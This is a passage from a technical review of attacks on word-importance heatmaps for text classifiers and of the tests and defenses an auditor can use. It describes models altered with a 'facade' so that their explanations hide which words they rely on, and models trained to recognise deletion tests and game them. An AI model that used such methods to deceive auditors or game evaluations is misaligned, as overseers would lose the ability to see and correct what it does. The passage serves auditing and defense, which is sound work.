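| 40–50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.36 |

With up to 10% of the words changed, the correlation for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell by 0.35 under the search and by 0.20 under random choice. Random choice therefore produces more than half of the fall, as it does for the other two models. Sinha and colleagues highlight a drop of over 20% in rank correlation when fewer than 10% of the words change, but random swaps nearly match or exceed that figure. The search made even less difference for DistilBERT on news items, where the correlation was 0.81 under the search and 0.86 under random choice.

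The search had a smaller effect on which words ranked in the top half of a sentence. With up to 10% of the words changed, DistilBERT's original and new top halves shared 77% of their words under the search and 81% under random choice. Two unrelated rankings would share about 50%. Much of the disruption may therefore be reshuffling within each half.

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) shows similar reshuffling in an attack on LIME's explanations of text. "Headaches" remained the most important word at every stage of the attack, with a weight between 2.8 and 3.1. Only the words below it changed places, and none of them had a weight above 0.4. A measure that treats all ranks equally can score this as a large change, although an analyst would reach the same conclusion from the rankings before and after the attack.

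Sinha and colleagues replaced negative correlations with zero before averaging, which understates the disruption. Two sentences with correlations of −0.4 and 0.4, for example, average 0.2 instead of 0. This matters most where many sentences have low correlations, as in the bottom row of the table.

Their results for LIME need more care because the paper prints the same 45 numbers twice for film reviews, once as rank correlations and once as overlaps between top halves. At least one set must be a mistake. Several of the numbers are far below 0.5, the overlap that unrelated rankings would produce, so all 45 are more likely to be rank correlations. If so, LIME's correlation for DistilBERT was 0.64 under the search and 0.79 under random choice, almost the same as for Integrated Gradients.

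The BERT model in the last column was trained on rewordings designed to change its predictions, yet its correlations were lower than those of the other two models. Sinha and colleagues did not test a BERT model without this training, so we can't tell whether the training lowered the correlations. But the result does show that a model trained to resist wrong predictions can still have unstable scores, which is why some researchers train for stable scores directly.

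The reworded sentences were also less natural. Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. For film reviews, it rose from 131 to between 238 and 287, depending on the model, even for the rewordings that the search selected.

### Measuring the change in scores against the change in text

A large change in the scores is less worrying if it takes a large change in the text. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore proposed a measure that takes both into account:

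k = the largest value, over nearby rewordings with the same label, of (change in scores) / (change in text)

The change in scores is again (1 − r)/2. The change in text is measured either with a sentence encoder, which represents a sentence's meaning as a vector, or by the rise in perplexity. A higher k means less stable scores. For text, k is the counterpart of the mathematical limits on how fast a gradient can turn.

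They also built a new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack. Instead of looking up synonyms, it hides words and asks a language model to suggest others that fit the context. One of their examples is the instruction "press the delete key", which a sentiment classifier labels negative:

| Attack | New text | Pearson correlation | Similarity of meaning | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextExplanationFooler | "newspaper the delete key" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
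| TransformerExplanationAttack | "hit the delete key" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |

The older attack treated "press" as a noun and produced nonsense. The newer one substituted "hit", which few readers would question, and changed the scores more. With "hit", the scores changed by (1 + 0.05)/2, or 0.525, and the text changed by a little under 0.02, which gives the ratio of 30. The "hit" example is the most convincing in either paper, because the two instructions mean the same thing and the classifier's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

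On the same datasets and classifiers as before, the new attack usually raised the estimate of k by 30% to 50% with a sentence encoder as the measure of change in the text, and by 50% to 150% with perplexity as the measure. Its rewordings were more fluent and changed the scores more.

But a replacement word can read fluently and still change the meaning. In a football story about an undefeated Pittsburgh quarterback, the new attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The encoder still gave the two texts a similarity score of 0.97. In another story, "introduce a chip" became "launch a specification". A high k can therefore occur because the encoder failed to detect a change in meaning.

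The ratio can also be high when the heatmap barely changes. If a rewording lowers the Pearson correlation only to 0.9, the change in scores is 0.05. Dividing that by a change in text of 0.001 would give a k of 50, well above the value for "hit the delete key". An auditor would need to see both parts of the ratio to know whether the rewording would change what a reader concludes from the heatmap.

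### Changing the label but not the heatmap

An attacker can also do the opposite and make the model err while keeping the heatmap from looking unusual. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing characters with ones that human readers see as similar but that are unfamiliar to the model. The attack starts with the highest-scored token and works down the list until the label changes, unless the order of the tokens' scores has changed too much.

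The experiments tested seven language models adapted to classification, including BERT and GPT-2, all of them small and several years old by 2025. The scores came from LIME, SHAP and gradient-based saliency maps. With saliency maps, the attack changed the label of 73% of film reviews and 69% of news items, altering about two characters on average. With LIME, the success rates were similar but the attack needed far fewer queries, about 34 for a news item compared with 259 for saliency maps.

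Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared the heatmaps from before and after the rewording using intersection over union, the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. Saliency maps on film reviews typically scored between 0.65 and 0.71. If two sets are the same size, a score of 0.7 means they share about 82% of their members. TextBugger, an older attack that ignores explanations, scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on the same reviews.

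The preserved heatmap may still be accurate. Suppose the attack replaces a letter in "tedious" and the model then labels the review positive, while the heatmap still highlights "tedious". The heatmap is right, because the altered word caused the error. An analyst who compared the heatmap with the label might wonder why "tedious" counted in favor of a positive review. The attack works best on someone who checks only that the highlighted words look relevant.

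The attack is also easy to weaken. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues converted lookalike characters to ordinary letters before the model read the text, the attack's success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from an average of 75% to 14%. Replacing whole words avoids this defense because every word in the new text is spelled normally.

### Steering a heatmap toward a chosen place

TextExplanationFooler and ExplainFooler change the scores as much as possible, in whatever direction is easiest. A writer with a motive usually wants a specific change. An applicant who plants a keyword, for example, needs that keyword to score low and words about experience to score high. Sinha and colleagues mention this danger, but neither method's objective includes a particular word to hide or promote. P@1 would be the natural measure of such an attack, and neither team reports it.

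The attack on CLIP in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* does have a chosen target. In one photograph that CLIP labels "bench", it redirects the heatmap toward the ground without changing the label. No reported probability changed by more than 0.004 in the main tests. The highest-scoring regions moved considerably on ImageNet (intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55) but less on Flickr30k, another set of photographs (0.73 to 0.87).

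The paper's evidence about why the attack works is inconsistent. It concludes that the heatmap barely moves without the part of the objective that targets it. But the reported overlap is 0.72 without that part and 0.79 for the full attack, and lower overlap means the heatmap moved more. An attack on pixels also provides little evidence about whether a writer could control what a heatmap highlights by choosing among ordinary words.

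### Whether the changed scores are false

All experiments in which rewording changes the scores but not the label face a basic objection. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model may process the reworded text differently. If it does, faithful scores should change too, and the experiment has revealed a property of the model rather than a fault in the scoring method.

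An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a classifier adds up a fixed number for each word and labels a phrase negative if the total is below zero. The writer changes "sometimes tedious film" to "sometimes slow film":

| Word | Original contribution | Original score | New contribution | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes | −0.6 | 15% | −0.6 | 50% |
| tedious → slow | −3.0 | 75% | −0.2 | 17% |
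| film | −0.4 | 10% | −0.4 | 33% |

The label stays negative and the rank correlation is −0.5, so this would count as a success for either attack. But both sets of scores are exactly right, because the classifier relies heavily on "tedious" and hardly at all on "slow".

Keeping the label the same does little to rule this out. Ju and colleagues note that even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half of the time on a two-label task. They also tested a BERT model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they deleted the question, the model gave the same answer in 64% of cases. A model can therefore keep its answer even when the words it relies on change.

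The attacks provide some evidence that the models processed the reworded text differently. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. If Integrated Gradients explains that probability and the baseline stays the same, completeness means the scores must add up to 0.41 less, so at least some of them have to change. On average, DistilBERT's confidence on film reviews fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four replacements, although RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98.

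The instability of LIME's scores is at best weak evidence for the same conclusion. LIME does not use gradients, so unreliable gradients cannot explain why its scores changed. But because LIME alters the text at random, it can give different scores for the same text on different runs.

Defenders of the experiments reply that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in earlier research. Ivankay and colleagues apply this assumption to medical records, arguing that a clinician would neither understand nor trust a model that gave very different explanations for seemingly identical texts.

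The reply is persuasive about usefulness. A clinician wants to know what in a patient's condition led to the prediction, and an explanation that depends on whether a colleague wrote "press" or "hit" does not provide that, even if it describes the model perfectly. The reply is weaker as an argument that the scores are false. It assumes that texts that look similar to a person are also similar to the model, and that equal labels mean similar outputs. The "clinton" example casts doubt on the first assumption, and the drop in confidence to 0.57 casts doubt on the second. "Hit the delete key" is a better test because the meaning and confidence hardly changed, but even there the model might rely on different words.

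Rewording can produce false scores. In the earlier toy model with a sine ripple, a tiny change to the input erased the first token's score, although that token barely mattered before or after. To show that a language model does this too, a researcher could run a deletion test on the original and reworded versions of a text. If deleting a word had the same effect in both but its importance score differed greatly, at least one of the scores would be misleading. Neither ExplainFooler nor TextExplanationFooler reports this comparison.

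So far, the rewording experiments are better evidence that heatmaps are unstable than that they can be forged. They show that a heatmap of one wording is a poor guide to how a model treats other wordings, even when nobody is trying to deceive, but they don't show that an applicant could plant a keyword, benefit from it and make the heatmap highlight other words instead.

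## Tests an auditor can run on a suspect model

A heatmap that ranks "the" as the most important word may be a sign of a facade, but untampered models produce strange heatmaps too. A strange score is stronger evidence of tampering if such scores are rare in untampered models.

### Strange scores without a forger

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of models that ought to be interchangeable. They trained 16 pairs of classifiers, one for each combination of four pretrained language models and four datasets. Within a pair, they kept the data and settings the same and changed only the random starting weights of the layers added on top of the language model. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts. For those texts, they took the top-scored quarter of the tokens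 from each classifier and calculated the intersection over union of the two sets. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose added layers they had reset to random weights. The table gives the averages.

| Scoring method | Two trained twins | Trained model and partly random copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
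| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

A value of 68% means that the two sets share about 81% of their tokens. Two random quarters of a text's tokens would have a value of about 14%, so the twins resemble each other, but their sets can differ widely on a single text. Both twins labeled one film review positive, yet their top six tokens had only "yarn" and "at" in common. One model's set also included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly".

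Classifiers from two different companies would probably agree less than these twins did, because the twins shared most of their weights. Training changed at most the last two layers of the pretrained network.

In the last column, plain gradients matched a partly random copy as well as they matched a trained twin. This suggests that they depend heavily on the pretrained network and little on the layers that make the final decision. It does not show that they ignore the model altogether, because the copy kept the trained model's entire pretrained network, and every gradient passes back through that network on its way to the tokens.

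Feng and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model a passage about where two football teams had trained and asked it where the Broncos had practiced for the Super Bowl. The gradient gave "Broncos" the lowest score in the question, although a person can't answer without knowing which team is meant. The model answered correctly with or without the word, and its confidence stayed at about 90%. The low score therefore described the model's odd behavior accurately, and a deletion test would also have rated "Broncos" as unimportant.

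Input reduction can leave fragments that people struggle to understand, even when the model is honest. On 200 reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers scored 81 out of 100 with the full question and 32 with the reduced one. Other workers compared each reduced question with one of the same length made by removing words at random, and they chose each kind almost equally often.

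### Checks on the scoring method

Some scoring methods would produce much the same heatmap for almost any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem and tried them on image classifiers. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. If a method explains what a network has learned, its heatmaps for these networks should differ from its heatmaps for the normally trained one.

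Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues ran. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. Their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but their signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost at once. The formula that Wang and colleagues used for text takes absolute values, so it may also hide changes that signed scores would reveal.

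Whether a method passes can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first check with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

Neither check can show that a particular model hasn't been manipulated. If an auditor randomized the weights of a merged model, the facade's weights would become random too. The heatmap would then change, and the plain gradient method would pass even though the original heatmap was false.

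### How much one odd score proves

With Wang and colleagues' sentiment classifier, a stop word got the top plain-gradient score in 97.2% of texts when the stop-word facade was present and 13.9% when it was not, or about seven times as often. If an auditor initially believes that one vendor in a hundred uses such a facade, one text with a stop word at the top raises the auditor's estimate for that vendor to roughly 7%, and three such texts in a row raise it to roughly 78%.

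The second figure is too high in practice because it treats the texts as independent, and an honest model can rank the same kinds of tokens highly in many texts. In a financial headline from Zafar and colleagues, an honest model's top quarter of tokens by importance included both the comma and the full stop, and the same model might well rank punctuation highly in other headlines.

One odd score is a reason to run more tests. A consistent pattern over hundreds of texts is stronger evidence, especially if unmanipulated models that the auditor has trained on similar data don't show it. Even then, the pattern shows only that the scores are unusual. To find out whether they are false, the auditor must compare them with a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on gradients.

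### Deleting words

The deletion test is the most direct comparison. The table shows its results for "The plot drags" on the invented merged model that gave "negative" a probability of about 70%. The probabilities after deletion are also invented.

| Deleted token | Importance score | Probability of "negative" afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 81% | 69% | −1 point |
| plot | 4% | 76% | +6 points |
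| drags | 15% | 38% | −32 points |

"The" has more than five times the score of "drags" but about one-thirtieth of its effect. If the auditor ignores the signs and converts the effects into shares, they come to 3%, 15% and 82%. These are close to the original model's scores of 5%, 20% and 75%, so the deletions have largely recovered the heatmap that the facade concealed.

This test should work on a real facade as long as its outputs stay nearly uniform on the shortened texts. Wang and colleagues did not run this exact test. Their closest experiment used HotFlip, whose wasted replacements suggest that the promoted tokens had little effect.

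Deleting one word at a time can miss a word that matters if another word provides similar evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull, tedious film" a 96% probability of being negative. Deleting either adjective might lower this only to 94%, while deleting both lowers it to 55%. An auditor who tested only single words would conclude that neither adjective mattered much. Deleting words in groups solves this problem but produces less natural text.

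#### Models respond unpredictably to damaged texts

In one example from *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) used the text "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier labelled positive with 99.1% probability. They replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words, starting with the one that Integrated Gradients scored highest. The probability fell to 71.7% after "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were replaced, then rose to 94.8% when only "words" was left. The label never changed, although the scores had picked out sensible words.

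This behavior varies greatly between models. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers recognized toxic comments about equally well. Yet for 86% of the comments, replacing words in this way never changed RoBERTa's label, compared with 9% for BERT. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91% of the comments were not toxic, and that removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A model that keeps labeling such a comment as harmless is arguably right.

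The paper attributes the erratic results of deletion tests to altered texts that are unlike anything in the training data. In film-review sentences averaging about 12 tokens, replacing two tokens moved the models' internal representations well away from those of normal sentences. Some of this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. The paper concludes that deletion tests can compare different explanations of one model but not different models. An auditor can therefore use deletion to check whether a suspect model's gradient scores are better than its SHAP scores, but comparing its deletion results with those of a competitor's model would show little.

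Gradient scores can also do badly on this comparison without any forgery. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from the highest-scored down and measured the share they had to remove before the label changed. For an unmanipulated BERT sentiment classifier, the share was 22% with SHAP scores, 50% with the length of the gradient vector, 62% with the gradient multiplied by the embedding, and 61% with tokens removed in random order. An auditor who treated a result no better than random as proof of forgery would have wrongly accused the model's developer.

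#### The choice of edit can decide the result

Ju and colleagues object that a deletion test is itself a way of assigning importance, so using it to judge another method measures how similar the two are rather than how faithful either is. They demonstrated the problem by comparing three scoring methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, measuring the average drop in the predicted label's probability after an edit to the text.

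| Scoring method | Delete top words | Replace top words with plausible ones | Blank out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (deletes each word in turn) | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg (averages over likely replacements) | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE (blanks out the surrounding words) | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method did best when the edit resembled its own procedure. A developer who chose the edit could therefore make a favored method look best.

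The objection matters less to an auditor with a specific question, such as whether changing "her" to "his" alters an applicant's rating. The auditor can test that swap without a general definition of importance. Swapping the word is also more reliable than deleting it, because the model might really receive the new text.

#### A model can detect the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built models that do well on deletion tests by recognizing them. They worked with a measure called comprehensiveness:

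comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

A high value is supposed to mean that the highlighted words mattered. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then trained a BERT model to distinguish complete texts, the highlighted words alone, and texts without the highlighted words. Their system returned the original classifier's prediction for complete texts and set the confidence in the original label to zero when the highlighted words were missing.

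On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention and from 0.26 to 0.83 for those based on Integrated Gradients. Accuracy on complete reviews did not change. For words highlighted at random, the case most relevant to forgery, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than the score for any genuine method without the trick. The paper prints the same results for random highlights on two different datasets, so one set may be a copying error.

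A forger could add such a detector to a facade, so that deleting the promoted words appeared to confirm their importance. Nobody seems to have built this combination, and it would have weaknesses. Hsia and colleagues needed a new detector for each scoring method, so the forger would have to guess which method the auditor planned to use. One missing word in a long text is probably harder to detect than the loss of every tenth token, and a grammatical replacement such as "his" for "her" leaves almost nothing to detect. The result might also look absurd, because a confident prediction would collapse when "the" was deleted.

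#### Deletion in generative models

For generative models, the quantity to watch is the probability of the answer that the model originally gave. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use two measures based on it. The first is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scored tokens or sentences. The second tests the scores as a set of predictions:

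1. Remove each part of the input with a probability of one-half, and record how likely the original answer now is.
2. Add up the importance scores of the parts that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, and calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded probabilities.

Because this procedure removes many parts of the input at once, it can detect two words that have the same effect on the output, which single deletions miss. However, half of the input is usually missing, so the model is tested on badly damaged texts.

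Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Their own scoring method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head by observing the effects of removals, consistently beat scores based on the length of the gradient. Nobody had tampered with these models, so if gradient scores predict the effects of removals poorly in a suspect chatbot, that alone is weak evidence of forgery.

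Their method could also help an auditor. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterward takes less than half the time of a single run. But the method relies on attention, which developers can manipulate. Suppressed attention would probably make the learned scores worse at predicting the effects of removing text, which the auditor could measure directly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test the method on manipulated models.

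### Checking the total with different numbers of steps

For Integrated Gradients, the auditor can also test completeness by computing the signed scores with several step counts and comparing each total with the one that completeness requires.

This exposes a fine ripple like the one in the first toy model. The auditor should include numbers with no common factor, such as 97 and 100, because the toy model's total is correct for 97 but wrong for 100.

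An untampered model can also give a wrong total if its prediction changes abruptly. Suppose that, on the way from baseline to text, the output stays at 0 until 52% of the distance, climbs steadily to 1 by 54%, and stays there. With 10 steps, each sampled at its midpoint, no sample falls on the climb and the total is 0. With 100 steps, two samples fall on it and the total is 1. The total for such a model settles as the number of steps grows. An untampered model is much less likely to give a total that is right with 97 steps and badly wrong with 100.

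The facade would probably pass this test. Wang and colleagues did not report the totals, but they found that the number of steps had little effect on their results, which suggests that the facade's slopes do not come from a fine ripple. Even a correct total doesn't prove that the individual scores are right, as the second toy model illustrates.

The check also cannot test plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the scores that the facade distorted most, because they have no required total. An auditor also needs the signed scores to run it, not just a rescaled heatmap.

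### Comparing several scoring methods

Wang and colleagues recommend using varied analysis methods, and their published results show that even two gradient methods can give results that differ much more for a merged model than for the original. In the merged sentiment classifier, the share of texts in which the first token ranked highest was 97 percentage points higher under the plain gradient method than under Integrated Gradients. The gap was 6 points for the original model, and still 52 points for the merged model when its original half had gone through the shrinking step.

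Agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad doesn't rule out manipulation, since the facade distorted both. The two can also agree because SmoothGrad added too little noise. Zafar and colleagues found that the default noise setting of 0.01 gave almost the same scores as the plain gradient, so they also tried larger values.

LIME and the versions of SHAP that use only predictions should be more useful, since the facade hardly changes the predictions. In the comparison by Zafar and colleagues, SHAP also responded most clearly to the final layers, with its overlap falling from 65% for twins to 29% for partly random copies. But their SHAP settings required more than 2,000 runs of the model per text, compared with 20 for a deletion test on a text of 20 tokens.

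Methods often disagree about unaltered models too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. The name "eastwood" scored highest of all tokens by the length of the gradient, lowest by gradient times embedding and by LIME, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients. An auditor who saw only the gradient-length and LIME scores might suspect that someone had altered the model to promote the name.

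Some disagreement between scoring methods is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no scoring method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, and they trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely report. For example, one method may compare the text with a row of zeros and another with versions of it with words missing. Before suspecting a forgery, an auditor should make these choices as similar as the methods allow.

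An auditor therefore needs to find a consistent pattern over many texts, because a conflict between two methods on a single text means little. If plain gradients almost always favor the first token and every other method almost never does, ordinary disagreement between methods is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor can check this by measuring the same gap in models that haven't been manipulated and were trained for the same task.

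Agreement does not clear a model either. A developer may have targeted several methods at once, as Dimanov and colleagues did with small networks.

### Retraining or copying the model

Wang and colleagues suggest removing a facade by fine-tuning, which trains the suspect model further on ordinary examples, or by distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the suspect model's outputs.

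Distillation is more likely than fine-tuning to produce a model without the facade. The student is trained only on the original model's outputs, which the facade barely changes, so little in its training pushes it to reproduce the facade's steep slopes. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the facade, and ordinary training does not penalize steep slopes at the input, so the facade might survive.

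As Wang and colleagues point out, the result would also be ambiguous. Both procedures produce a different model, so the heatmap might change because the facade has gone or because the new model uses different words. The second explanation is realistic, since the twins that Zafar and colleagues trained had no facade and gave mostly the same predictions, yet their scores differed noticeably.

Further training can considerably change the results of analyzing an honest model without harming the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained a question-answering model to be less confident about meaningless fragments. Input reduction then left an average of 5.0 words of a question, up from 2.3, while accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. Their training aimed at this kind of change, so it probably had a larger effect than ordinary fine-tuning would.

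An auditor could reduce the ambiguity by also distilling models known to have no facade. If distillation normally leaves the top-scored words fairly similar, but in the suspect model it cuts the share of texts whose top-scored word is a stop word from 97% to 14%, a facade becomes a likely explanation. The auditor still couldn't tell from the student's heatmap which words the suspect model used, because two models can make the same decisions about biographies even if one relies on pronouns and the other on first names.

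### Planting a shortcut

All of these comparisons suffer from the lack of a correct answer, because nobody knows which words a real model relies on. Bastings and colleagues get around this by training a model to rely on words that they have chosen:

1. Take a dataset and add copies of some of its texts, with a special token inserted into each copy. In the simplest version, one token always means a positive label and another always means a negative label.
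2. Train one model on this mixture and a second on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that contain the special tokens. If the first model is almost always right and the second is right half of the time, the first must be using the special tokens.
4. Score those texts and count how often the special tokens come out on top.

The researchers also planted shortcuts that depended on two tokens appearing together or in a certain order. BERT models trained on a mix of the original data and planted texts were at least 99.7% accurate on the planted texts, compared with 50% for models trained only on the original data. The shortcuts barely affected accuracy on ordinary texts, which fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

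Some popular versions of the scoring methods missed even simple shortcuts, and a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as the choice of baseline, or the use of logits instead of probabilities, could considerably affect the results. An auditor can use these findings to choose a scoring method before examining a suspect model.

Tests that require control over the training data can't show whether a finished model contains a facade. A model that the auditor trains won't contain the developer's facade, and a developer who trains the test model can leave the facade out until the test is over.

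An auditor could instead fine-tune the suspect model on texts with a planted shortcut. If the new version followed the shortcut almost perfectly, the auditor would be nearly certain that it relied on the shortcut, and heatmaps that still favored "the" would be misleading. A correct heatmap would prove less, because fine-tuning changes the model and might have removed the facade. There appears to be no published trial of this approach.

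An auditor can also test a heatmap against a shortcut that the model has learned by itself. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". An auditor could change the 3 to a 9 and see whether the label flips. If it does, the rating matters, and a trustworthy heatmap should highlight it. This test works on a finished model without retraining, but the auditor has to guess what the shortcut might be.

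### Looking for a second network in the weights

An auditor with access to the weights could also search them for the facade. Wang and colleagues expect this to be difficult because a developer can shuffle the rows and columns of the merged matrices to break up the blocks of zeros, then add small random numbers to the zeros. In preliminary experiments, neither step affected the merged model's output.

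Shuffling alone does little to hide a second network. The auditor can treat each internal unit as a point and draw a line between two points wherever the weight connecting them is not zero. If the points before the output layer fall into two groups with no lines between them, the model contains two separate networks, whatever the order of the rows. Small random numbers in place of the zeros would add lines everywhere, so the auditor would have to ignore weights below some threshold. Ordinary compressed models can also contain many weights near zero, but they would not normally split into two such groups. The test would not detect a model trained directly to mislead.

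### Which tests have a result on a manipulated text model

| Test | Status for a text model with a facade |
|---|---|
| Deleting words | Indirect evidence from HotFlip |
| Checking the total | No totals reported |
| Plain gradient against Integrated Gradients | Results published, with a large gap on most tasks |
| Gradients against LIME or SHAP | Proposed by Wang and colleagues, with no results |
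| Fine-tuning or distillation | Proposed by Wang and colleagues, with no results |
| Planted shortcut | Results for honest models only |
| Searching the weights | Preliminary work on hiding the facade, none on finding it |

Most of the missing experiments would take little work or computing time. Wang and colleagues released their code, the merged classifier is small by current standards, and a deletion test on a 20-token review takes 20 extra runs. Someone could compare the deletion, LIME and SHAP results for the original and merged models by training only the models described in the 2020 study.

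## Smoothing and training methods that stabilise importance scores

Besides testing a model for forged scores, a defender can try to make the scores harder to forge. Some defenses change how an analyst computes scores from a finished model. Anyone with the weights, including an outside auditor, can apply these, but an adversary may anticipate them. Other defenses change how the developer trains the model. These can protect an honest developer's model against people who reword its input, but they don't help an auditor when the developer has altered the model.

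### Smoother units for computing the scores

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so a tiny change to an image can switch the unit's part of the gradient on or off. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit while computing the scores, and keeping the original network for predictions:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βx))

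They found that a β of about 1 works well. With that value, moving a unit's input from −0.1 to 0.1 raises its slope only from 0.475 to 0.525.

They first altered images so that a dog's heatmap, for example, matched a cat's, while the network's output stayed almost the same. Lowering β then restored the original heatmap for all the scoring methods they tried. Attacks directly on the smoothed scores were also much less effective than attacks on unsmoothed ones. Calculating these smoothed scores takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs a pass for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies.

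The drawback is that the scores now describe a different network. At an input of zero, a softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69 where a ReLU outputs 0, and such differences can build up over dozens of layers. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the units of a trained ResNet50 image classifier. Its heatmaps then barely changed under attack, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among their ten categories. An analyst who uses this defense should first check that the smoothed network still makes the same predictions as the original.

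Language models such as BERT have less to gain from smoothing, because their GELU units are already smooth. A GELU bends most sharply at zero, where it bends about as much as a softplus unit with β = 3.2.

### Averaging over noise or over methods

SmoothGrad's averaging has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single unit, softplus smoothing is the same as averaging the gradient over noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much SmoothGrad scores can change for any model whose output stays between −F and F. Moving the input by a distance d changes the scores by at most 2Fd/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling σ cuts this limit to a quarter.

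This limit is only useful for small moves. The length of a SmoothGrad vector is at most about 0.8F/σ, so two of them can differ by at most about 1.6F/σ. Once d exceeds about 0.8σ, the limit is looser than that and adds nothing. To limit the effect of replacing "tedious" with "slow", an analyst would need noise on the scale of the distance between the two embeddings. The average would then blur each word with its neighbors in embedding space, making the explanation worse at distinguishing between words, which is its purpose.

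Averaging mostly performed better in experiments on images, where an attacker can make very small changes. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and a variant with uniformly distributed noise resisted attacks better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on most measures. The advantage was especially clear on ImageNet. When they tested attacks designed for plain gradients on the other methods, using 200 ImageNet images, the attacks disturbed Integrated Gradients more than either kind of averaged score.

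Averaging helps less if the model's scores are already stable. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) attacked Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For an ordinary classifier, averaging raised the rank correlation between the scores before and after the attack from 0.17 to 0.38. For a classifier already trained to give stable scores, averaging lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.45.

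Another option is to average the scores from several methods. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) cite Rieger and Hansen's finding, from the same year, that combining methods often makes heatmaps more resistant to altered inputs. An attacker then has to fool several methods with one change. Averaging is less promising against an altered model. In the merged sentiment classifier, the first token received on average 67.8% of the plain-gradient score and 4.2% of the Integrated Gradients score. Averaging the two gives it 36%, which would still rank it highest in many sentences. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the methods, which an auditor could have used as evidence of forgery.

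### Projecting onto the directions of real data

Anders and colleagues showed that a developer who alters a model can freely choose its gradient in directions in which real data never vary. They also designed a defense, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe as estimating the surface on which real data lie and projecting the explanation onto it. The projection discards the part of the explanation that the developer can choose.

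In the earlier loan example, real applicants vary only in gender and in income, with taxes rising in step with income. Projecting the altered model's weights for gender, income and taxes (0.9, 400.1 and −1,000) onto these two directions gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03. Projecting the honest model's weights (0.9, 0.1 and 0) gives the same result. The projection therefore removes the forgery, and gender's share of the score is about 88% for both models.

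However, the estimate of the surface must be very accurate. If the auditor estimated the tax rate as 0.41 instead of 0.40, gender's share for the altered model would be only 7%. A bank that expected this defense could add a larger multiple of the hidden quantity, so that even a smaller error would keep gender's share low.

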